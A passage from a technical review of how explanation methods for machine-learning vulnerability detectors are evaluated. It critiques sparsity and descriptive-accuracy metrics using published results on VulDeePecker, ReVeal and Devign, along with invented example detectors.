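| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each line's output | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Defining concepts separately instead of writing them out in the rules | 7.9 | 13 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Among correct answers, going from two lines to ten added an estimated eight or nine seconds. Lage and colleagues write that the effect of length on time was statistically significant only for food, but their p-values (0.003 for food and 0.00001 for medicine) suggest that they meant medicine. Length had no significant effect on accuracy in either domain. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they believe this turned any extra difficulty into extra time. They also excluded people who failed the practice questions, so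 the result applies to readers who could already do the task.

Participants also rated ten-line lists about 0.4 points harder to use than two-line lists on a five-point scale. Lage and colleagues warn that pay may partly explain this, because Mechanical Turk workers earn more per hour when they finish sooner. An earlier study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), found the same pattern of slower answers and lower satisfaction, with much less effect on accuracy. Some kinds of added complexity may have raised accuracy slightly, which would fit findings that harder tasks can make people think more slowly and carefully.

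Longer explanations took longer to use, which gives fairly good support to the argument that they demand more effort. The results don't support the claim that shorter explanations are easier to understand, because people who read ten lines answered about as accurately as people who read two. One new concept took as much time as five or six extra lines, so length was not the most time-consuming kind of complexity.

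Other studies that Lage and colleagues review also give mixed evidence on whether shorter explanations are better. Kulesza and colleagues found in 2013 that complete explanations of a recommendation system were important for forming an accurate idea of how it worked. In a 2015 study of clinical software by Bussone and colleagues, very detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the system too much, while short or absent explanations prevented this but lowered trust. Lower trust may be better for an analyst who checks alarms from a fallible detector.

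*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes a way to test explanations on an algorithm that stands in for the human user. Adding informative detail to an explanation can help the algorithm, given enough data, but can make the explanation harder for a person to use. Removing lines therefore discards information but makes the rest easier to take in. Which effect is larger depends on the reader and on the lines removed.

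### What a count leaves out

The participants in these experiments read about apartments and aliens. Code is different because its lines depend on one another, and a count of highlighted lines doesn't account for those dependencies.

Sparsity ignores position, so shuffling the relevance scores among the lines changes none of the sparsity measures compared earlier. On the Libxml2 overflow, a reader can take in SmoothGrad's two lines (6 and 8) together, while GradCAM's two (23 and 32) have a memory request, an error check and the crash site between them.

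Position matters for the Android example too. LEMNA includes a constraint that pushes neighbouring features towards similar scores, so it tends to mark whole passages. In the excerpt that Warnecke and colleagues print, it marks all 13 consecutive instructions. These count as 13 separate things to inspect, although an analyst might read them as a single passage. An explanation with 2,048 features is still hard to understand, but the ratio of 2,048 to 14 probably overstates the difference in effort.

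Counting highlighted lines also doesn't measure whether an explanation shows both the cause of a flaw and its symptom. In Libxml2, lines 6, 23, 26 and 31 together trace the flaw from the overflow to the crash, but they score worse on sparsity than GNNExplainer's explanation, which consists only of the memory request at line 26. From line 26, a reader can see that the size of the block depends on `size`, but not how `size` could be negative. To find that out, the reader has to go back to line 23 and then into `xmlStrlen`, so the shorter explanation may lead to more reading.

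Lage and colleagues found that participants were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had a name and a separate definition than when the rules used the full definition in place of the name. A function call such as `xmlStrlen` is also a name with a definition elsewhere. If an explanation highlights only the call, the reader has to look up the definition, and the sparsity score does not include that work.

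In 2021, Ganz and colleagues gave an example in which an explanation does cross from one function to another. Openfire, a chat server written in Java, had a flaw (CVE-2019-18394) that let an attacker choose an address for the server to contact. The function `doGet` read a host name from the user's request and passed it to `getImage`, which built a web address from it and fetched an icon. A graph-based detector found the flaw. The researchers took the 10% of nodes that SmoothGrad ranked highest and connected them into a small graph. This graph leads from `doGet` through the call to `getImage` and ends at an if-statement that only checks whether the icon is already in a cache, where a programmer would expect the code to check the host name.

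Reading a host name from a request and looking in a cache are both normal, so neither end of that path would help much alone. The explanation is useful because it shows that the user's input reaches the web request unchecked. Cutting it to its two or three strongest nodes would improve its sparsity but could easily remove that connection.

### Sparsity as a necessary condition

Defenders of sparsity can reply that they never claimed it was enough on its own. Warnecke and colleagues write that descriptive accuracy and sparsity "must *both* be satisfied by an effective explanation method", and note that a method can be sparse while marking meaningless features. Ganz and colleagues say that analysts have to consider all of their criteria together. They also use "suitability" to mean only that an explanation could be interpretable.

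This is a fair answer to the charge that they equate short with good. But a necessary condition only requires an explanation to be short enough for an analyst to read, and shortening it further does not make it better. GNNExplainer's one line and LineVul's three would both be short enough by any reasonable limit, yet the usual sparsity scores improve with every further reduction.

Researchers also use the scores to rank methods, which goes beyond treating sparsity as a minimum requirement. In 2021, Ganz and colleagues compared general explanation methods with graph-specific ones by giving a point to the best method on each detector under each criterion. The graph-specific methods had the best sparsity on all three detectors but were weaker on descriptive accuracy and stability. The researchers recommended two of them, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, for locating vulnerabilities, and gave sparsity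 as one of the reasons.

Experiments with security experts could show where the limit lies. Ganz and colleagues agreed that such a study would provide more insight, but judged it intractable and proposed their criteria as a trade-off. This is understandable for their own comparison, since experts would have had to read many functions for each of the 36 combinations of twelve explanation methods and three detectors. Experts are also much harder to recruit than the 3,800 participants in the apartment experiments, who were paid about $7,300 in total.

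Researchers could test the premise behind sparsity with much less work than ranking all those methods. They would need one detector, one explanation method and a set of functions known to be either flawed or false alarms. They would show some programmers the top three lines and others the top ten, then record how long the programmers took, how much other code they opened and how often they were right.

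## What a sparsity score cannot show

An explanation method could, without using the classifier, always give the first line of a function a relevance score of 1 and every other line a score of 0. For a function of n lines, its MAZ area would be 1 − 1/n, which is 0.97 for 34 lines and 0.995 for 200. Its entropy would be 0, the best possible value. But the heatmap would be the same for a vulnerable function and a harmless one, so an analyst would learn nothing from it about the classifier's verdict.

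Real methods rarely score as well on sparsity as one that always marks the first token. On VulDeePecker's 50-token snippets, this constant method would give an area of 0.98, while the sparsest of the six methods that Warnecke and colleagues tested reached 0.839. It would also do well on three of their other criteria, because it always returns an explanation, returns the same one on every run and takes almost no time. It would probably do badly on descriptive accuracy, because the first line of a C function usually holds only its name and parameters, and deleting that line should barely affect the classifier's verdict.

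A heatmap that marks nothing scores even better. If every score is 0, all of them lie within any distance of zero, so the MAZ area is 1. Warnecke and colleagues got such a heatmap from SHAP for a harmless app in Drebin+, an Android malware detector. Deleting random features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious, so the verdict never changed and SHAP had nothing to fit its model to. The researchers estimated that methods of this kind fail on more than 65% of the Drebin+ data.

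### Sparse but inaccurate explanations

Published measurements include less extreme cases of the same problem. The two main papers score descriptive accuracy in opposite directions, so comparing their figures takes care. Warnecke and colleagues (2020) report how much of the detector's original score remains after they remove the top-ranked parts, so lower is better. Ganz and colleagues (2021) report how much accuracy the detector loses, so higher is better. Both papers summarise the removal curve by the area under it.

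| Detector | Method | Sparsity (MAZ area) | Descriptive accuracy | Better accuracy is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker, 2020 | Integrated Gradients | 0.839 | 0.574 | lower |
| | LRP | 0.827 | 0.625 | lower |
| | Gradients | 0.816 | 0.856 | lower |
| | SHAP | 0.813 | 0.869 | lower |
| | LIME | 0.745 | 0.571 | lower |
| | LEMNA | 0.416 | 0.764 | lower |
| ReVeal, 2021 | GNNExplainer | 0.73 | 0.15 | higher |
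| | PGExplainer | 0.73 | 0.16 | higher |
| | random scores | 0.52 | 0.18 | higher |
| | CAM | 0.14 | 0.29 | higher |

On VulDeePecker, SHAP is sparser than LIME (0.813 against 0.745) but much less accurate (0.869 against 0.571, where lower is better). Anyone choosing between them by sparsity would pick the least accurate of the six methods over the most accurate.

Warnecke and colleagues write that sparsity and accuracy are not correlated, but their figures only partly support this. On DAMD and on Mimicus+, a detector of malicious PDF files, the six methods rank in exactly the same order on both criteria. The orders are also close on Drebin+, except that SHAP came fourth for sparsity and last for accuracy. Sparsity can therefore be a good guide to accuracy, but it failed on the one detector that analyzes source code, and nobody could have told this from the sparsity scores alone.

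On ReVeal, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer produced the sparsest explanations, but removing their top nodes lowered the detector's accuracy less than removing random nodes did. The gap was only 0.02 to 0.03, and the random baseline had a standard deviation of 0.014 over five runs. These two methods were not unusually bad, since random removal lowered accuracy more than eleven of the twelve methods did. The exception, CAM, is a forerunner of GradCAM and produced heatmaps far denser than random ones.

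The other two detectors in the 2021 study gave mixed results. On Devign, Integrated Gradients was the most accurate method (0.31) and the least sparse (0.15), while PGExplainer was the sparsest (0.81) and hardly more accurate than random scores (0.09 against 0.08). Devign is weak evidence because the researchers' version of it classified only 56% of functions correctly, so there was little to explain. On Vulas, a set of Java vulnerabilities, GNNExplainer was the sparsest (0.83) and was clearly more accurate than random scores (0.29 against 0.19), but SmoothGrad was more accurate (0.34).

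Outside security, Rathee and colleagues also found that a sparser explanation can be less faithful. In one test, they used a graph network called APPNP on Citeseer, a network of scientific papers linked by citations. Among the methods with graded scores, the sparsest multiplied each gradient by its input and had an entropy of 1.52 (lower is sparser). When the researchers kept what it marked and randomised the rest, the prediction survived 17% of the time, the same as with an empty explanation. GNNExplainer was slightly less sparse (1.68) but preserved the prediction 62% of the time. Zorro, which gives each part a yes or a no, was sparser (1.07) and more faithful (96%) than both, so an explanation can be both sparse and faithful.

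### Sparsity built into the method

Some methods produce sparse heatmaps because their designers told them to. GNNExplainer is the clearest example. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, set out to find the subgraph G_S that carries the most information about the prediction Y:

maximise MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y | G) − H(Y | G_S).

Here H(Y | G) is the uncertainty about the prediction given the whole graph. It is constant for a trained network, so the task is to minimize H(Y | G_S), the uncertainty given only the subgraph.

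A graph has exponentially many subgraphs, too many to try. GNNExplainer instead learns masks, which hold a number between 0 and 1 for each part of the graph, and adjusts them gradually. *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (2024) writes the practical objective as

minimise L(y, ŷ_S) + λ · (‖M_E‖ + ‖M_V‖ + H(M_E) + H(M_V)),

where M_E is the mask over edges and M_V the mask over nodes. The loss L grows as the prediction from the masked graph, ŷ_S, moves away from y. The terms ‖M_E‖ and ‖M_V‖ penalise large masks. In *BrainNNExplainer* (2021), which adapts the approach to brain networks, the size penalty is simply the sum of all mask elements.

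The two H terms penalise mask values between 0 and 1. For one mask element m, the entropy is −m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m), which is highest when m is 0.5 and falls to 0 when m is 0 or 1. A mask that keeps every edge at 1 therefore has zero entropy without being sparse, so this entropy is a different quantity from the one Rathee and colleagues use to measure sparsity.

The size penalty measures nearly the same thing as the sparsity score. If the largest of a mask's n elements is close to 1, the MAZ area is about 1 − ‖M‖/n, so any reduction in the penalty raises the area. This relation is less exact in the 2021 figures because Ganz and colleagues converted edge scores to node scores before measuring sparsity. They still regarded the high sparsity of the graph-specific methods as expected, since these methods are designed to keep the prediction while making edges less probable.

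The weight λ controls how sparse the result is. Suppose that keeping each of five edges lowers the loss by 0.5, 0.2, 0.04, 0.008 and 0.002 respectively, and ignore the entropy terms. GNNExplainer then keeps an edge if doing so lowers the loss by more than λ. It keeps four edges with λ = 0.005, three with 0.01 and two with 0.05. The fraction form of sparsity rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and then 0.6, although the detector and the function stay the same.

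Researchers use different mask-size weights. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists weights for five datasets. On two of the datasets, GNNExplainer's weight was 0.005 and PGExplainer's was 0.05, so differences in sparsity between the methods would partly reflect these settings.

PGExplainer has similar penalties. *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists one for size, one for mask values that are not close to 0 or 1, and an optional one that favours connected subgraphs. In *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) reported that on all but one of their datasets, PGExplainer remained competitive without any penalties. A smaller mask therefore does not necessarily come from a better search.

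There is a good reason to build sparsity into the method. The loss term stops it from discarding edges that the prediction needs, so a successful search gives an explanation that is both small and sufficient. A sufficient explanation can still have poor descriptive accuracy. If a function has two unchecked calls to `strcpy`, and either one is enough for the detector to flag it, GNNExplainer can leave one out of the explanation without changing the prediction. When researchers then delete the marked call, the detector still flags the function because of the other, and descriptive accuracy is poor. This may be why GNNExplainer did poorly on ReVeal, or the nodes it marked may have mattered little to the prediction. Its sparsity score would be 0.73 in either case.

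### Unstable scores and root nodes

PGExplainer's sparsity on Vulas was 0.77, with a standard deviation of 0.14 over five runs. Seven of the other eleven methods scored within one standard deviation of this, between 0.63 and 0.91, so a single run could plausibly have put PGExplainer ahead of all seven or behind them. GNNExplainer's sparsity on the same data varied by only 0.001, so random variation affects some methods more than others.

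PGExplainer gave its sparsest heatmaps for the Devign detector. Its sparsity there was steady and the highest of all, but Ganz and colleagues doubted that it had much information to use. PGExplainer estimates an edge's importance from the lists of numbers that the network computes for its nodes. In deep graph networks these lists can become nearly identical, a problem called oversmoothing. The average distance between them was 0.21 in Devign, compared with 0.88 in the Vulas detector and 1.0 in ReVeal.

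Root nodes, which explanations tend to overrate, also distort the score. Suppose a graph has 333 nodes with random scores between 0 and 1, which gives an area of about 0.5. Raising the root's score to 2 halves all the other scaled scores and increases the area to 0.75. This is higher than the area GNNExplainer achieved on ReVeal, even though the root is uninformative and the other scores are random.

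Something close to the constant-line method appeared on Devign. Ganz and colleagues took the top 10% of nodes in each explanation and compared the types of node found in vulnerable and harmless functions. They called the difference contrastivity and computed it as

χ²(x, y) = ½ Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² / (xᵢ + yᵢ),

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the shares of node type i in the two groups. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the groups have no type in common. Two of the general methods, Excitation Backpropagation and Linear Approximation, had a sparsity of 0.80 but a contrastivity of only 0.02. The researchers observed that methods with very low contrastivity put most of their relevance on root nodes.

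Contrastivity would detect a method that always marks the same type of node, but not one that produces noise. Random scores had a contrastivity of 0.40 on ReVeal, higher than any real method, presumably because a random sample of nodes reflects real differences between vulnerable and harmless code.

### Requiring both criteria

The simplest remedy, which Warnecke and colleagues recommend, is to require both sparsity and descriptive accuracy. Doing so rules out SHAP on VulDeePecker and, in most cases, the constant-line method. But researchers need to decide how much of each property is enough.

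A modest requirement would be that a method beat random scores on both accuracy and sparsity. On ReVeal, none of the twelve methods does. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer pass only on sparsity, CAM passes only on accuracy, and the other nine fail on both. On Vulas, six methods pass, including SmoothGrad, GradCAM and GNNExplainer. On Devign, eight pass, most of them by 0.01 or 0.02 on accuracy. These eight include the two methods with a contrastivity of 0.02. Integrated Gradients and CAM are by far the most accurate methods there, but they fail because their heatmaps are too dense.

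Requiring sparsity is useful for rejecting explanation methods, but a method that passes may still highlight lines that don't contain the vulnerability. The detector itself may rely on harmless lines, so *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025) compares the most influential lines with the known location of the vulnerability. Ganz and colleagues used crashes for a similar purpose in 2023.

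### Multiplying the scores

A product turns two criteria into one ranking. Drichel and Meyer (2023), in *False Sense of Security*, used one to compare twenty explanation methods for classifiers that recognise domain names generated by malware. Infected machines try many such names until one leads to the attacker's server. The explanations assign relevance scores to the characters of a name, and the combined score is

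sparsity × (1 − fidelity),

where fidelity is measured like Warnecke and colleagues' descriptive accuracy, so lower is better.

Multiplying sparsity by fidelity corrected the sparsity ranking. A variant of LRP called α2β1 was the sparsest method at 0.791, but Integrated Gradients, with a sparsity of 0.751, had better fidelity. When Drichel and Meyer measured fidelity by deleting characters, the product was 0.655 for Integrated Gradients and 0.634 for the LRP variant. The correction was justified, because they noticed that the LRP variant sometimes marked only characters that counted against the prediction, even when the classifier was very confident.

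Lower in the ranking, the order depends on how researchers remove a character. Deleting it shortens the name, while replacing it with a padding symbol keeps the length but gives the classifier an unfamiliar input. The LRP variant scored higher than B-cos, a method that requires a modified network, when characters were deleted (0.634 to 0.562), but B-cos scored higher when they were padded (0.518 to 0.481).

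The product also did not predict which methods the researchers would prefer. Another LRP variant, z⁺, ranked third from last on the product with deletion, but Drichel and Meyer named it one of the three best methods in their study. It had done well with padding, and its explanations changed little when they retrained the classifier.

Applying the same idea to the earlier results gives a sensible ranking on VulDeePecker and a bad one on ReVeal. On VulDeePecker, Integrated Gradients gets 0.36, LIME 0.32 and SHAP only 0.11. On ReVeal, higher accuracy is already better, so accuracy can be multiplied by sparsity directly. This gives PGExplainer 0.117, GNNExplainer 0.110, random scores 0.094 and CAM 0.041. CAM comes last, well below random scores, even though it was the only method whose nodes mattered more than randomly chosen ones.

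Multiplying sparsity by accuracy lets sparsity compensate for inaccuracy at an arbitrary rate. A sparsity of 0.8 with an accuracy of 0.5 scores the same as a sparsity of 0.5 with an accuracy of 0.8. An analyst has no reason to value the two equally, because a denser heatmap takes somewhat longer to read, while an inaccurate one may lead the analyst to the wrong code.

### Comparing explanations of equal size

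Researchers can instead require every method to mark the same number of lines and compare only how accurate the choices are. The constant-line method would then have to mark, say, the first ten lines, and would gain nothing from brevity. This is the best of the three remedies because researchers don't have to decide how to weigh brevity against accuracy.

The accuracy figures from 2020 and 2021 already work this way at each step, since the researchers remove equally many parts for every method. However, the area under the curve combines results at very different sizes. Ganz and colleagues removed between 1% and 75% of the nodes, and an analyst who will read a tenth of a function has no use for the result at 75%. Removing less than 10% of the nodes was enough to bring the detector close to guessing on Vulas, while most methods needed to remove more than 40% on ReVeal. A short explanation could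 therefore cover most of what the detector relied on for Vulas, but probably not for ReVeal.

Which method ranks higher can depend on the explanation size chosen. Suppose removing method P's top line lowers the detector's score by 0.4 and removing its next four lines changes nothing, while removing each of method Q's top five lines lowers the score by 0.1. P ranks higher with one line (0.4 against 0.1), but Q ranks higher with five (0.5 against 0.4). Researchers should fix the size before they see the results and base it on how much an analyst will read. They should also measure size in lines rather than nodes, because a single root node can span a whole function.

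Some methods produce explanations that cannot be cut to a given size. Rathee and colleagues planted misleading connections in a citation graph, retrained the network and checked which explanations found them. They took the top 20 nodes from methods with graded scores, but Zorro does not rank its nodes, and on one network it returned 40 on average. Zorro found 83% of the planted nodes there and Gradients found 58%, but Zorro had returned twice as many nodes. Of the nodes returned, 25% were correct for Zorro and 29% for Gradients.

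Comparing explanations of equal size controls only for length. The ranking still depends on the accuracy test, and a test that deletes code can produce inputs unlike any the detector saw in training.

### Suitable uses for sparsity

Sparsity can reveal a faulty heatmap. In the 2021 study, six methods all had a sparsity of 0.14 on ReVeal, and their scores on the other three criteria in the same table also matched to two decimals. That sparsity is close to 0.125, the value obtained when every node has the same score and the six measured points of the MAZ curve are joined with straight lines. The heatmaps may have been almost flat, or the rescaling may have flattened them, since one very faint negative score can push all the positive scores towards 1. A researcher who sees such a value should inspect the raw scores before ranking the methods. An area of exactly 1 is also suspect, because the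 heatmap may be empty.

The plain count of highlighted lines can also be used to estimate how much an analyst will have to read. If a team can review 500 lines a day and the detector flags 100 functions, the team has time for five lines per function.

Analysts can also use sparsity to choose between explanations that are equally good in other respects. On VulDeePecker, LIME and Integrated Gradients had almost the same descriptive accuracy (0.571 and 0.574), but Integrated Gradients was clearly sparser (0.839 against 0.745). This is a sound reason for an analyst with access to the network's weights to prefer it. On Vulas, SmoothGrad and GradCAM were also close in descriptive accuracy (0.34 and 0.33), but their sparsity scores (0.78 and 0.77) were too similar to favor either method.

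## Criteria that ask the classifier to judge its own explanation

Descriptive accuracy tests whether the classifier's prediction depends on the lines an explanation marks, which sparsity cannot test. Researchers use the classifier both to produce the heatmap and to check it. Ganz and colleagues argued in 2023 that this "double use" makes descriptive accuracy a poor guide to real vulnerabilities.

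### How descriptive accuracy is computed

For one input, a researcher ranks the parts by relevance score, removes the k highest, runs the classifier on what is left and records its new score for the original verdict. Warnecke and colleagues write this as

DA_k(x, f_N) = f_N(x | x₁ = 0, …, x_k = 0)_c,

where f_N is the neural network, x₁ to x_k are the k most relevant features of the input x, and c is the class that the network first predicted. They repeat the measurement for larger values of k and average it over the dataset, which gives a falling curve. A steep fall means that the method ranked influential features near the top. On Mimicus+, which describes each PDF file with 135 features, the curves for Integrated Gradients, LRP and Gradients had finished falling after 25 removals.

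In their 2023 experiments, Ganz and colleagues fixed k at ten lines and recorded the drop in the detector's performance, for instance its accuracy. This differs from Warnecke and colleagues' version in how it treats the detector's mistakes. If an explanation finds the lines behind a false alarm, removing them can correct the verdict and raise the detector's accuracy. ReVeal classified 77.89% of its test functions correctly. If a method found the decisive lines in every function, so that removing them reversed every verdict, accuracy would fall to 22.11%, a drop of about 56 points. The same perfect method applied to a detector that is right half the time would produce no drop. Warnecke and colleagues' version avoids this problem because it tracks the score for the original verdict, whether or not that verdict was correct.

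Researchers also have to decide how to remove part of an input. Warnecke and colleagues set features to 0 in Drebin+ and Mimicus+. In DAMD they replaced instructions with a no-op, an instruction that does nothing, and in VulDeePecker they replaced a token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) with zeros. For code graphs, the 2021 study removed nodes. A zero in Drebin+ can naturally be read as the app lacking a certain permission or web address, but a zero vector in VulDeePecker does not stand for any token of C.

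### The double-use argument

Ganz and colleagues make their argument briefly, and it is easier to assess as a list of premises:

1. An explanation method estimates how strongly each line influences the classifier's verdict.
2. Descriptive accuracy measures how much the same classifier's output changes when researchers remove the highest-scoring lines.
3. A classifier may rely on lines that have nothing to do with the vulnerability.
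4. If it does, a method that marks those lines will get a high descriptive accuracy, because removing them really does change the output.

High descriptive accuracy therefore does not show that the marked lines are related to the vulnerability. An explanation can also score highly by marking unrelated lines that the classifier has wrongly learned to rely on.

Ganz and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that separates pictures of boats from pictures of cars. The classifier might learn to check for water. Removing the water and the coastline would then lower its performance sharply, so an explanation that marked them would score well even if it marked no part of a boat.

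The argument seems sound to me as a matter of logic, but

 premise 3 is an empirical claim that may hold for one detector and fail for another. If a detector relies only on code that belongs to real flaws, descriptive accuracy and veracity will usually agree. A good test result does not establish this, because the test functions may contain the same misleading features as the training functions.

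The argument also applies to some intrinsic criteria more directly than to others:

| Criterion | Reads the heatmap | Runs the classifier again | Uses outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | yes | no | no |
| Descriptive accuracy | yes | yes | no |
| Distance from a marked line to a crash | yes | no | yes |

Computing sparsity does not require running the classifier a second time, so the classifier does not judge its own explanation. Sparsity still cannot reveal the classifier's mistakes, because it does not depend on what the marked lines contain.

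### A detector that relies on a debug macro

A hypothetical detector shows how both criteria can favour the wrong explanation. It gives every function a score of 0.1, adds 0.7 if the function contains a certain debug macro, and adds 0.1 if it contains an unchecked `memcpy`. A function that scores above 0.5 counts as vulnerable. The detector might have learned these weights from training data in which most vulnerable functions came from one project that used the macro.

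Suppose a function contains the macro and an unchecked `memcpy`, and an earlier line miscalculates the copy's size. The detector correctly flags the function with a score of 0.9. One explanation marks the macro, and another marks the `memcpy` and the size calculation.

| Explanation | Lines marked | Score after removal | Drop | Marks the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debug macro | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | no |
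| Copy and size calculation | 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | yes |

The macro scores highest on both sparsity and descriptive accuracy, and removing it reverses the classifier's decision. A researcher who required an explanation to do well on both criteria would still choose the one that doesn't reveal the flaw.

Now suppose the developers retrain the detector on better data, so that the macro adds nothing to the score and the unchecked copy adds 0.8. The function still scores 0.9, but removing the copy and the size calculation now lowers the score by 0.8, and removing the macro changes nothing. This reverses the order of the two explanations on descriptive accuracy, even though the code, its flaw and the explanations themselves are the same as before.

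Their order on sparsity stays the same, because the macro still takes up one line and the flaw takes up two. If the macro had covered three lines, the correct explanation would have scored better on sparsity with both detectors, but only by luck.

Ganz and colleagues suspect that using a classifier both to produce an explanation and to judge it is a bigger problem when the detector and its explanation are trained together. LineVul and VulDeeLocator, which are trained this way, had less sparse heatmaps than the separate explanation methods, but their descriptive accuracy was "up to 400% better".

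Both systems learned their explanations from patches, the edits programmers made to repair flawed functions, and a patch can be some distance from the flaw. The researchers suggest that LineVul marks line 23 of the Libxml2 function because buffer length calculations often appear in patches. This is plausible, but the high descriptive accuracy could also arise because a method built into a detector describes that detector better. LineVul is also a different kind of network from ReVeal and Devign, and removing any ten lines may affect it more.

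### Removing lines from the Libxml2 function

Ganz and colleagues apply their argument to CVE-2016-1834, the overflow in `xmlStrncat`. ReVeal stopped classifying the code as vulnerable when they removed the lines SmoothGrad had highlighted, 6 and 8, but not when they removed line 26, which GNNExplainer had highlighted. SmoothGrad therefore scores better on descriptive accuracy, which they call misleading because line 26 is closer to the crash.

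This example supports them less well than the boats do. The counter overflows at line 6, so the explanation that did better on the test was one that includes the origin of the flaw. The comparison is also uneven, because two lines were removed for SmoothGrad and one for GNNExplainer. Removing lines 6 and 8 separately would have shown which of them ReVeal's prediction depended on.

Source code raises a further difficulty because deleting a line produces a different program with its own correct verdict. Without line 26, the pointer `ret` has no value when line 31 copies data to it. That is still a serious memory error, so ReVeal's unchanged verdict was arguably correct. Without line 8, `xmlStrlen` ends without returning the count that line 23 uses. C does not define what happens then, and `size` could end up negative. A perfect detector would probably flag both edited versions.

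ReVeal's change of verdict is therefore good evidence that it relied on the counter, the return statement or both. The change is not evidence that the remaining code was safe, and the unchanged verdict for line 26 does not show that the line is irrelevant to the flaw.

### Redundant evidence

A low descriptive accuracy can also mislead, as in the earlier case of two unchecked `strcpy` calls, either of which was enough to trigger the alarm. Ganz and colleagues point out that a classifier may withstand the loss of its most important features because it generalises well.

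A second invented detector starts at 0.1, adds 0.6 if a function contains at least one unchecked `strcpy`, and adds 0.2 for an unchecked `memcpy`. A function with two unchecked `strcpy` calls and one unchecked `memcpy` scores 0.9. Removing either `strcpy` leaves the score at 0.9, because the other still adds the 0.6. Removing the `memcpy` lowers it to 0.7. With k = 1, the `memcpy` looks like the only line that matters, but removing both `strcpy` calls lowers the score to 0.3.

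Shapley values handle this case better because they average a line's effect over every order in which lines could be added. They give each `strcpy` 0.3 and the `memcpy` 0.2. A method that computed them exactly would rank the three lines sensibly but still show no drop until k = 2, so it is better to look at the whole removal curve than at a single point.

Redundancy makes comparisons between detectors especially risky. A detector that recognises a flaw from several signs is better than one that depends on a single token, but its explanations will tend to have lower descriptive accuracy. In the 2023 experiments, most values were close to zero, and the researchers found that descriptive accuracy gave no useful information about Devign. It does not show whether the explanation methods failed on Devign or Devign still had enough evidence after losing ten lines.

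### Inputs unlike the training data

Removal also creates inputs unlike those in the classifier's training data, and its output on them may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary inputs. Suppose the detector with the debug macro gives 0.3 to any code with an unmatched brace because its training data contained no such code. Removing a closing brace would lower the function's score from 0.9 to 0.3. An explanation that marked the brace would get a drop of 0.6, six times the drop for the faulty copy, although the brace contributed nothing to the original score.

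In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025), Cohen, Chefer and Wolf altered randomly chosen pixels in images by deleting them, blurring them or replacing them with an average colour. A person could still see most of each picture, but the image classifiers changed their predictions. When the researchers used these alterations to score explanations, the results often failed to separate real heatmaps from random ones. Deletion failed in this way on all four networks they tested.

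They also noticed that these tests ranked SmoothGrad first on the convolutional networks. Its heatmaps scatter relevance across the picture, and they suspect that scattered damage disrupts a network more than the loss of one compact region. Something similar might explain why random nodes did so well on ReVeal in the 2021 study, since a random selection damages many parts of a graph. Researchers could check this by comparing each explanation with random lines that are equally scattered.

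*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats the meaning of a feature's absence as a modelling choice and describes three common options. A researcher can replace the missing part with a fixed value such as zero, average the classifier's output over typical replacements, or average it over real inputs that share the remaining parts. The last option keeps the inputs realistic, but it requires knowing how the missing part depends on the rest of the input. For a line of C, that would mean knowing which lines programmers write between a given beginning and end.

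Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, make the related objection that some tests work so much like the explanation methods they assess that they mainly measure the resemblance between the two. LIME and SHAP, for instance, set parts of the input to zero, much as Warnecke and colleagues' test does. But LIME had the best descriptive accuracy on VulDeePecker and SHAP the worst, so resemblance alone does not guarantee a good score.

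### More natural replacements

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the marked pixels with a believable alternative. They use Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to repaint the most relevant 10% to 50% of the picture to match the classifier's second most likely class. If the classifier labels a picture "boat" and its second most likely class is "car", the generator paints a car over the marked area. The explanation gets credit only if the prediction changes to "car", and not to an unrelated class such as "jigsaw puzzle" or "fountain", which the older tests sometimes produced.

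The test separated real heatmaps from random ones on all the networks and ranked GradCAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method, above SmoothGrad on the convolutional networks. It improves the handling of unnatural inputs but does not remove the double use of the classifier, because the classifier's output still determines whether the repainting succeeded.

Cohen and colleagues add to the circularity by running the explanation method again on the new picture to confirm that the repainted area caused the change. They weight each success by the share of the new top pixels that lie in the repainted area or were already relevant to the second class. A method that always marked the centre of the picture would get full weight every time, because its heatmap would never change.

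In a user study, the new ranking agreed with people's preferences much more closely than the older rankings did. Cohen and colleagues see this as evidence that an explanation can be both faithful and convincing. But people cannot see what a classifier relied on. If a classifier recognised boats by the water, most people would presumably still prefer a heatmap that marked the boat, and a score's agreement with them would be evidence against the score.

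For source code, a similar test could replace marked lines with natural code, for instance an unchecked copy with a checked one. In the debug macro example, it would replace the macro with an ordinary statement, and the detector's score would again fall from 0.9 to 0.2. More natural inputs give better evidence of what the detector relies on, which in this case is the macro.

### How sparsity affects other scores

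Researchers often report sparsity and faithfulness as separate qualities, but how widely a heatmap spreads its relevance can change its faithfulness scores. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, compared eight explanation methods on photographs. Among other measures, they used these four:

- **Deletion** removes the most relevant pixels step by step and takes the area under the curve of prediction scores, so lower is better.
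- **Insertion** starts from an empty image and adds the most relevant pixels first, so higher is better.
- **Average drop** multiplies each pixel by its relevance, which darkens the irrelevant parts, and records the percentage by which the prediction score falls.
- **ROAD** works like deletion but estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours. Its designers had found that the shape of the deleted area alone can reveal the class.

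Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad produced very sparse maps. Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred these maps and measured them again on a network called ResNet-50.

| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Average drop (lower is better) | ROAD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.500 | 0.059 | 96.9% | 0.292 |
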